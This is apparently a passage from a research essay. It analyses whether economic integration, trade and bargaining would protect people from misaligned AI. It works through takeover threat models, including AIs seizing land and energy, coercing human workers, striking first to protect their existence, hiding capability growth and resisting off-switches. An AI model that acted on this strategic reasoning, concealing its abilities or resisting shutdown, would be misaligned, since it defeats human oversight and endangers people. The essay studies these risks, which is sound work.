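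Forecasters have not published separate dates for the three abilities, but they have estimated dates for related milestones. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing the humans from any major industry has always cut its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would grow nothing by themselves. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could first produce anything in an industry, however badly. She thinks AI research may be very near that point, and she would not be totally shocked to learn that it had already passed it.

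| Milestone | Forecaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI research could continue, however slowly, without people | Cotra | Within a couple of years |
| An AI could direct a whole society, with people as its hands | Lee | A decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people can |
| AIs could maintain and multiply themselves with no people | Cotra | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
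| AIs could maintain and multiply themselves with no people | Lee | Under 10% within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |

Cotra and Lee are therefore about forty years apart on full self-sufficiency. Much of the gap comes from their disagreement over whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra suspects the brains, which are improving quickly and could operate bodies that factories already make. Lee thinks current machines are nowhere near matching the human hand and break too often. A person can work for decades with food and rest, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a new Google model for controlling robots as an advance in both dexterity and reliability. Better control may improve dexterity more than reliability, since software can't stop a motor from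 wearing out.

Lee also points to small delivery robots, which he watched carry lunches around a university campus six years before the debate. He wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and the company behind them grew, but they still aren't everywhere. He expects the step from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots to take 10 to 20 years alone. That is slower than Denain and Rivière's faster scenarios imply, but Denain and Rivière assume that the robots work and consider only how many factories could make.

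Cotra's forecast also includes a route that hardly uses humanoid robots. Very capable AIs might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. If that worked, the number of gearboxes available would tell us little about how far AI systems depend on human workers. The evidence so far counts against this happening soon. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

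### Profit removes the restraint

AI systems could become independent of people without anyone intending it. A company that replaces a technician with a robot is trying to save money, but each replacement leaves the system needing slightly fewer humans. This weakens the argument that economic integration protects people, because integration gradually removes the dependence on humans that the protection comes from. A misaligned AI would not have to build robots in secret, since it could do its job well while its owners bought them.

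Replacing human workers with robots could save a lot of money. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Binder also estimates how quickly an economy of such machines could grow, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in building far more factories than people can staff. If factories could also make the workers, nearly all output could go into further expansion, and he estimates that physical production would double about every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but to less than two years. Binder assumes that AI can do any human cognitive work and that simple robot bodies are good enough. His estimate is of how fast the dependence on human workers might fade once those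 conditions are met, and it gives little indication of when they will be.

Planned Obsolescence predicts a race to automate as soon as AIs can manage every step of their own production. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Lee expects firms to keep some human workers, because he thinks the cheapest arrangement for most jobs will be a specialised robot that does 95% to 99% of the work and a person who carries parts to it or fixes it. His examples include people who crawl under floors to connect fibre and the one person at a mine in Chile who handles what the machines can't.

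This seems right about firms, which have no reason to spend a fortune automating a rare job that someone will do for an ordinary wage. It is less reassuring about a misaligned AI with its own money. If the AI wanted to stop depending on people, it might pay far more than such jobs are worth to automate the last of them.

Binder also argues that the last few tasks requiring people need not hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of labour. That would take a little over four years if production doubled every year, and he expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. More worryingly, the same calculation implies that production would need only a twentieth of the workers if it did not grow at all.

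### Needing some people

Barnett accepts that AI systems' physical dependence on humans protects people only for a time. When Byrnes gave the example of an AI that starts a pandemic, Barnett replied that in the short run the pandemic would disrupt the economy the AI relies on. Any survivors would retaliate, and humans would still control enough of the physical world to punish the AI. In the long run, he argued, human labour would matter less and a backlash would be weaker, so AIs could harm people more easily, though by his hunter-gatherer argument they would also have less reason to.

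AIs might stop needing human workers while humans still commanded armies and could order a shutdown or build rival systems. The AIs would then have lost one reason to spare people, and these human powers would still give them a strong reason to remove people. But the same powers would mean that an attack could fail, so a rational AI might still hold back.

AI systems' dependence on human workers also protects fewer people than it seems to. If tens of millions of workers keep today's AIs running, they are around 1% of humanity or less. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and many others, so the number of people whose deaths would endanger the AIs must be higher, but it still leaves out a great many.

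An AI might also need workers without needing their skills. Lee agrees that people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions long before robots could do everything, although he hopes they would refuse. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, he describes a similar stage in which superintelligent AIs coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Taiwanese engineers' knowledge, now one of humanity's better bargaining chips, would then be worth much less.

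Forcing millions of people to work would be difficult. According to the Mercatus Center article, people would resist an AI that was trying to exterminate them by wrecking computers and robots. Workers inside power stations would be well placed to do this. But the article also predicts that an AI would look for human partners and reward them, and many people would probably accept good pay and protection from whoever offered it. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to maintain something like a functioning country. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, because a small number of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough.

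## Whether trade protects people whose labour is worth little

Trade between AIs and humans would probably benefit both, but people could still earn too little to eat. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two parties can both profit from trade even if one is better at everything. Many optimists expect this to hold between AIs and humans, and even AIs that could run their own power stations and chip factories might gain by employing people.

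### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other things than a trading partner would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) explains it with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

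Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hot dogs, although it is slower at making them. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 buns, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the stronger party is a group of AIs and the weaker one is a person whose daily work is worth $3 to them. The AIs gain by hiring the person for $2, and the person is $2 better off than with no job. But the person needs food, shelter and heating. If machines could earn $10 a day with the land and energy these require, the person has to pay about $10 a day for them on an open market. Even a wage of $3 leaves the person $7 short. Someone who owns enough land can still live on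 it, but a person with only labour to sell can't earn enough to meet these needs.

Ricardo compares trading with not trading, and the person is alive in both cases. The comparison leaves out a third case, in which the person is gone and machines use the land. An AI that could bring this about would gain $10 a day and lose work worth at most $3. Yudkowsky likewise objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. He gives the example of the European settlement of America, where Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land.

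Yudkowsky's title refers to a much larger version of the problem, in which a superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would lose it about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay. Offering the AI something in return wouldn't be enough either if it could produce the same thing more efficiently by using the sunlight itself. This seems right about an AI that cares nothing for people. If it cared about them even slightly, it would matter a great deal that sparing the Earth takes so little energy.

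The gains from trade also depend on the stronger party being unable to take what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay people whom they can rob or force to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that an AI will trade with people already protected by other guarantees, but that trade does not make those people any safer.

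### Wages after full automation

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines an AI doctor whose one-hour appointment is worth $1,000 and uses a gigaflop of computing power. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could do electrical engineering worth $2,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, for a total of $2,200. Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for computing power.

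The example works because computing power is scarce and people can survive without it. But they need energy and land, and Smith acknowledges that AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He gives two precedents in which markets sent local resources to rich people far away. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving households short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. When he reposted the essay about two years later, he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

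Smith doubts things would go that far. He expects governments to step in, and he points out that computing may stay scarce even where energy is plentiful, because chip factories are so expensive. But he also assumes that humans own the AIs and collect their profits, and he lists AIs demanding ownership of their own as a worry. His case for well-paid work therefore depends on human ownership, which a misaligned AI would threaten.

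In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages when AI can do every job and computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work.

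Restrepo shows why people could not indefinitely keep the bottleneck jobs that suit them best. The number of people is roughly fixed, so their output in those jobs would stay about the same while machines produced ever more of everything else. Eventually it would be profitable to use machines for that work too. He adds that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, since a very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods itself and set their relative price.

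In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the amount of computing power, $H_s$ is the number of workers with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them in the task where replacement is hardest. $A$ is what a unit of computing power adds to output. A worker earns $A c_s$, the value of the computing power that the worker saves. If the computing power needed to do your job could produce $5 an hour elsewhere, you earn $5 an hour, however rich everyone else becomes. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise machines would do that work too.

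Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain, about $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers today, and up to $10^{54}$ in the long run. At the higher figure for the brain, ten billion people would together perform $10^{28}$ operations per second. That is less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the long-run total, and labour's share of income would shrink to about the same fraction.

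A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Restrepo proves that wages as a whole would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they could earn their old wages there, so in an efficient economy their labour must be worth at least as much outside the zone.

The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If land or minerals are scarce too, the people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo agrees that the argument then fails. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that combined income from wages and land would still rise, which would help people who own land and can keep it.

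Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo, think the benefits to workers are much less certain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers would start from partial automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

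Matthew Barnett is the leading advocate of peaceful integration, but he is pessimistic about wages. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they do so within 100. Barnett argues that the supply of some resources, such as land, is fixed, so as AIs multiply, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output. When only humans work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the shortage of labour pushes wages back up. AIs that cost less to sustain than humans would remove this floor. Barnett thinks new technology might keep wages high for many years, but he doesn't think it can improve forever, because growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$.

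The economist Philip Trammell has set out more exactly when full automation lowers wages. Let $K$ be capital, including robots, and $L$ human labour, with $A$ and $B$ measuring how productive each is. If output is $AK + BL$, a worker earns $B$ however many robots there are. If output is $\sqrt{AK + BL}$, doubling both inputs less than doubles output, as one would expect when land is scarce. Once robots do 99 times as much work as people, output is then ten times what it was without robots, and the wage is a tenth of what it was. Trammell thinks the first kind of economy is a reasonable approximation for now, since only a small share of income goes to natural resources. Barnett replied that he and Trammell had identified almost the same conditions. They differ mainly in how much weight they give those conditions.

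Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. Workers earn more when they have good tools, but owners of capital choose between making tools for workers and making machines that need no workers. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, owners shift their investment to the machines, and workers are left with only the most necessary tools.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates full automation within 20 years and within 5, and in both cases wages collapse as full automation approaches. Scarce minerals make the outlook for wages worse. Trammell disputes the paper's calculation of where wages would settle, because it depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant. I think the safest reading of this literature is that both high wages and starvation wages are possible in theory, and that starvation wages become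 more likely as machines compete with people for resources in fixed supply.

Some economists expect people to remain necessary. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people will keep an essential physical job if replacing them would take more computing power than the world can ever have. That is true, but the long-run estimate of computing power that Restrepo cites is so large that the limit may never matter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that humans will still be needed because someone has to decide what AIs should do, check their work and accept liability for it. Human owners might pay well for this, but a misaligned AI working for itself would have little reason to pay people to check whether it was doing what they wanted.

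The cost of computing also gives human workers some protection. Neil Thompson and his co-authors cite a study of computer vision which found that employing people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But prices for some kinds of AI have fallen much faster. Epoch AI, in *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. If an AI could do a job for $100,000 a year and its price kept falling at that rate, it would cost under $8,000 after one year and about $600 after two. Nobody could then earn much more than that for the same work. The cost of automating jobs that need a robot body will probably fall more slowly.

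People could also live on income other than wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, partly through income from investments. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect most of the gains to go to a narrow group unless governments redistribute them. Share ownership in the United States is already extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9, where 1 means one person owns all the shares.

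### What happened to horses

Horses are the standard example of workers who had a comparative advantage and lost their jobs anyway. *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began, and fell to fewer than two million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

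For most of the nineteenth century, better machines did not make horses redundant. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses pulled them to and from the station. Engines replaced horses only when they could make the short trips too. Smith notes that the typical American's income rose by about 50% between 1974 and 2022 despite much automation. This is good evidence about machines that do some of what people do, but the horses' first century with steam would have looked similarly encouraging, before engines replaced them.

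Clark remarks that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that this wage would not have paid for its feed. Smith says feed was getting cheaper, and puts more weight on the valuable urban land that stables took up and the time that horses took from their owners. Either way, horses could still pull things, but most cost more to keep than their work was worth. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

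People differ from horses in ways that might save them. They own property, vote, can fight and buy things from one another, and they may be harder to replace. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader argues that if AIs were perfect substitutes and cheaper to sustain, it would make sense to get rid of the humans and spend the money for their upkeep on more AIs. The reply is that perfect substitution is "a very big if", because being better at a narrowly defined job isn't enough. That is a fair reason to doubt that every job will disappear soon. But the other differences concern law and force, and would protect people whether or not their labour was worth anything.

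### Thompson's four games

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, expects even a superintelligence to stop short of full predation. He bases this on four games in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), in which an AI that makes paperclips tries to obtain zinc that humans own. Each game puts the humans in a weaker position than the last.

**Sanctions.** The AI first decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would rather steal unpunished than buy, but it would rather buy than be punished for stealing. It therefore buys if it expects punishment, and it should expect punishment only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it. Suppose they would lose 80 by accepting it. If they would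 lose 30 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys. If they would lose 90, they will accept the theft, so the AI steals.

Thompson accepts that humans might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could then steal many small amounts, none worth the trouble of punishing. Humans who expected this would have a reason to punish even small thefts, but Thompson's game ends after a single theft, so it leaves this out.

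In the flight scenario, the AI is too strong for humans to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The game repeats every year. People stay if the AI takes only part of their output, but if it steals everything, they move their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only part, because it prefers a moderate amount every year to a large amount once and little afterwards. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". The protection disappears if the AIs agree not to compete for people.

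Under a monopoly, one AI dominates and people cannot move to a rival. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country gains from its prosperity and so limits what he takes. By the same reasoning, an AI would gain more by taxing people and leaving them enough to keep working, because seizing everything this year would leave them little reason to produce next year.

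Let $S$ be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, $T$ the yearly tax it could collect instead, and $s$ what it would get each year after a seizure. Let $\delta$ be its discount factor. Taxing forever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$, and seizing is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. The AI does at least as well by taxing if

$$\delta \geq \frac{S - T}{S - s}.$$

With $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, the threshold is $60/90$, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 400 and seizing at 190, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 80 and 110, so it seizes. The same condition determines the choice between skimming and stealing in the flight game.

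Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. It might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that people would invest more and it could collect more tax. He also warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have suggested to make them less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have every reason to take what it could immediately.

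An AI with no natural lifespan may still expect to lose its position. If it expects a 40% chance each year of being displaced by a rival, its discount factor can't be above 0.6, which is too low for it to prefer taxing in the example.

**Credit.** In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take something, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Humans move first. They know the AI would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI can take what little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. Suppose buying zinc is worth 40 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 30. The AI pays in advance if receiving 40 later is worth at least 30 now, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.75. The humans deliver because the AI would otherwise recover the debt by taking what they have.

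Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. Humans do not need to organise a strike in the game, because each producer has a reason not to make things that the AI will steal. Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, but if the AI is patient, humans receive the full value of a sale, which is more than they keep when a monopolist taxes them.

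The bigger difficulty is that trade protects humans only if they can withhold something useful to the AI. In Restrepo's future economy, half of humanity could stop working without causing much disruption. If he is right, threatening to stop work would have little effect.

### When machines can use the land

Thompson assumes that $T$ is larger than $s$, meaning that the AI would get less each year after a seizure than it would have collected in tax. This makes sense if only people can produce zinc, because people who have lost everything will produce less of it. But an AI with enough robots could work the mines itself, and $s$ would then depend on what machines can produce with the land, energy and equipment that people used to have. Thompson doesn't work through this case. The following calculation does, keeping $S = 100$ and $T = 40$ and changing only $s$.

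| Yearly yield after seizure, $s$ | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1.50 |

A discount factor is always below 1, so once $s$ reaches 40, no AI is patient enough to prefer taxing. With $s = 60$ and a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is worth 640 and taxing is still worth 400.

If a person's work is worth $3 a day and an AI could earn $10 a day with the land and energy that person uses, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than by taxing the work, which could yield at most $3. A rational autocrat would therefore gain least by keeping alive the people whose wages would not feed them.

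Patience can even make seizure more attractive. Suppose the AI has to spend most of the first year building robots, so that seizing yields only 20 that year but 60 in every later year, while taxing still yields 40 a year. The AI then prefers to seize only if it is patient enough to have a discount factor above 0.5. In this case, contrary to Thompson's warning, a short-sighted AI is less dangerous than a patient one.

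Thompson argues that a superintelligence would want people to go on producing zinc, even if it were better at mining, because its processing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering. This is Smith's argument about the doctor and the engineer, and it has the same weakness. It explains why the AI wouldn't want to use its best computers for mining, but the AI could use the seized land and energy to build more computers, or simple robots that mine well enough.

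The other games have similar problems. People who flee to a rival can take their skills but not their land. In the credit game, the AI could steal the mine even though it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. Thompson argues there that people who produce only for themselves have too little to be worth robbing, but he counts only what they produce, and they would still be living on land that the AI could use.

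None of this makes $s$ larger than $T$ today, because AIs still depend on human workers. Thompson's model seems most useful for a period when AIs have become too strong for governments to control but still need people to produce things. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Once machines can make better use of people's resources than people can, the first two conditions are enough.

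### Slavery and indifference

Thompson also considers whether an AI might enslave people. He treats this as a form of monopoly in which the AI owns everything people produce and pays them no wages. A patient slave owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over the long run, and it would avoid torture that reduced output. He concludes that self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

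This is a very limited protection, as Thompson partly acknowledges by calling the scenario grim. It also depends on the slaves' labour being worth at least as much as their upkeep. If human labour were worth $3 a day and upkeep cost $10, a profit-seeking owner would not keep slaves. An AI would educate a child only if this paid better than spending the same money on a machine, and it would have no economic reason to look after people who could never work.

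An AI might instead have no interest in anything people own. Thompson thinks such a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, but its work might still do enormous harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, following Ronald Coase's argument that the parties to such a conflict can often reach a deal if bargaining is easy. The greater the harm, the more people would be willing to pay.

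People would certainly be willing to trade, but it is hard to see what they could offer. By assumption, the AI doesn't want their goods, and Thompson doesn't suggest anything else. People might promise not to attack the AI or sabotage its machines, but that promise would be valuable only if they could still do some damage and the AI believed they would keep their word.

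## Why bargaining between humans and AIs could break down

People who could still wreck an AI's data centres would have something to bargain with even if nobody wanted their labour. A war would harm both sides, so both could gain from a deal that avoided it. Political scientists have long reasoned this way about states, which leaves them to explain why states ever fight.

### Why both sides should prefer a deal

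The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides want the same thing and can either divide it or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but both sides suffer losses from the war. Suppose the prize is worth 100, an AI would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, fighting would give the AI $0.6 \times 100 - 10 = 50$ and humans $0.4 \times 100 - 10 = 30$. Both do better than they would by fighting under any division that gives the AI more than 50 and less than 70.

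These divisions make up the bargaining range. If the prize is 1, the AI wins with probability $p$, and war costs the AI $c_A$ and humans $c_H$, then the AI's share $x$ has to satisfy

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_H.$$

The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, however much their goals conflict. This is the strongest general reason to expect compromise between humans and misaligned AIs, because it doesn't require the AI to like people or need their work. The earlier takeover calculation treated the AI's prospects under peace as fixed, but here humans can improve them by offering more, which they would prefer to fighting.

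Fearon's assumptions are modest. There must be a true probability of each side winning, neither side can favour risk for its own sake, and the two sides must be able to divide the prize in any proportion. He thinks states can divide almost anything if they add money or concessions on other matters, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Lotteries can also divide a prize, and Mafia families have used them to share out construction contracts. A paperclip maximiser, which values every unit of resources equally, would meet Fearon's assumptions. An AI that cared only about having everything would not, since half the world would be worth nothing to it.

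A deal inside the range can still be bad for people. An AI that bargained well could hold humans to 31, barely more than they would get from war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI with no concern for people and finds that humans end up below their baseline if the AI has strong bargaining power, even while it depends on them completely.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks there is a significant chance that bargaining would fail. One reader of the paper's online introduction doubted that humans or AIs would act as a single party. Goldstein replied that AIs need only enough coordination to rival a state. They might start by going on strike against the companies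 that use them, then pool money and eventually pay for their own police. They could also fight a civil war without having a government.

### Neither side can measure the other

A deal requires the two sides to have similar views about who would win a war. Suppose the winner would take resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. If humans think they have a 70% chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, humans expect 60 from a war and the AI expects 50. No division of 100 can give both sides what they expect from fighting. With these losses, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

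Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds of winning a war between humans and AIs would be hard to judge. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into those odds. Humans and AIs have never fought, and they might fight over computer networks instead of land. Weapons that kill people, such as nerve gas, may not damage a data centre. Even an AI's developers understand little about how it makes decisions, and it may behave differently in war than in testing.

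These are reasons for uncertainty, which is different from disagreement. Two sides that are equally unsure can both give the same side a 60% chance of winning, and if they dislike risk, their uncertainty will make them keener to make a deal. Goldstein therefore also gives reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people might keep seeing AIs as obedient tools and assume that humans would certainly win. Either side might also bluff.

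Bluffing is central to Fearon's account, because otherwise the two sides could tell each other how strong they were. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's forces. Japan couldn't correct them by saying its forces were strong, since the Russians had no reason to believe it. Revealing its plans as proof would have made them less likely to work. An AI that had found a way into military networks would have the same problem, because people would fix the flaw as soon as the AI proved it existed.

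People can examine an AI much more closely than Russia could examine Japan, by running copies of it, testing it in simulated battles and studying its internal workings. But an AI that is still growing stronger may have a reason to look weak, whereas a state that wants a better deal usually has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

### Why a deal made today may not hold next year

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know the odds exactly, because of a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. Goldstein thinks the growth of AI power would create this problem.

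Suppose the prize yields 10 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. Humans who fight now get 30, as before. If they wait a year and the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.95, the AI can expect $0.95 \times 90 - 10 = 75.5$ from fighting over the remaining 90. It will therefore insist on at least 75.5, leaving humans at most 14.5. Even if humans keep all 10 from the first year, they end up with at most 24.5, so they do better by fighting now.

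Both sides would prefer a lasting 60–40 split to this war, which gives them 50 and 30. But the AI can't be trusted to keep to the split. To make waiting worthwhile for humans, it would have to leave them at least 20 in the later years. That would leave it with 70, and by then it could get 75.5 by fighting. In this example, humans attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, as Fearon says of declining states, even though they don't expect the AI to attack them.

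The size of the shift matters a lot. In the table, humans keep the first year's 10 and then make a new deal with the AI, whereas they can expect 30 from fighting immediately.

| AI's chance of winning after a year | Humans' total if the AI demands as much as it can | Humans' total if the AI takes only what it could expect from war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 24.5 |

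At 0.60, humans do better by waiting. At 0.75, the decision depends on how hard they expect the AI to bargain. At 0.95, they do better by attacking, however generous they expect the AI to be within these limits.

The speed of the shift in power also matters. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts lie behind several kinds of commitment problem, and Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational states may be able to bargain through gradual ones. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war rises by only four percentage points a year, from 0.60 in the first year to 0.96 in the tenth. No single year's loss is then large enough to make fighting worthwhile for humans. But if the AI demands as much as it can, humans' yearly income falls from 7.6 in the first year to 4.4 in the fifth, and they get nothing from the sixth year onwards. Their total is 30, the same as they would have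 got from war.

This calculation complicates Barnett's argument that AIs will gain power gradually. Gradual growth does make war less likely, but it doesn't ensure that people keep anything. (The arithmetic also assumes that people who have nothing left will accept this because fighting would be worse. They might not if they were starving.)

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a rapid shift. First, researchers have found scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the data and computing power used to train it. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Third, AIs might improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. Scaling laws seem the weakest reason, since they describe smooth and predictable gains. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence for the third, but faster progress on well-defined tasks falls far short of a sudden military advantage.

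Some concessions would shift power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and humans become weaker if they let it improve itself. Fearon describes a similar dispute in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon adds that this kind of problem causes war only when even the smallest possible concession shifts the balance of power sharply. Humans and AIs could transfer computing power a little at a time, but a partly working off-switch may be useless.

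### What an AI would do if it saw this coming

An AI that expected humans to attack would have a reason to attack first. Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

The danger is greater if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose the AI has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first but only 45% if humans do. It then needs at least 65 to make holding back worthwhile. Humans could expect 45 from attacking first, so they will leave the AI at most 55, and no peaceful division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that an advantage this large has often caused wars between states, because countries have usually lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow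 the range of deals both sides would accept and make other bargaining problems worse. The advantage of striking first could be unusually large against an AI that runs in a few known buildings, and much smaller against one with hidden copies.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans choose whether to trust an AI or pre-empt it, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI's incentive to fight is weak enough, the game can end in either peace or mutual attack, depending on what each side expects. If the incentive is strong enough, only conflict is stable. Fearon doubts that two states would fight if they both wanted peace and only needed to coordinate, because they could talk to each other. The same seems true of humans and AIs, provided that neither has a reason to lie.

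An AI might also make itself less threatening. In the ten-year example, it expects 50 from an immediate war. If it let people limit its power enough to keep its chance of winning at or below 65%, humans could wait safely, and the AI could get as much as 68.5 in peace. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of the sources of its strength. For this reason, European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

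The AI would do even better if it could hide its growth. Humans who thought its chance of winning would stay at 60% would see no need to attack, and a year later it could demand at least 75.5. People who understood this would be suspicious of an AI that seemed to have stopped improving. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* likewise treats the growth of AI power as both a commitment problem and an information problem, since humans may not know how capable the AI has become.

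### Limits on violence

Goldstein's remaining worry is that a war between humans and AIs would have few natural limits. He borrows the idea of a focal point from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who have to pick the same positive number without communicating tend to choose 1 because it stands out. Schelling thought that enemies limit wars similarly, by stopping at a coastline or refraining from using nuclear weapons. Each side expects the other to notice the limit and respect it.

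In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

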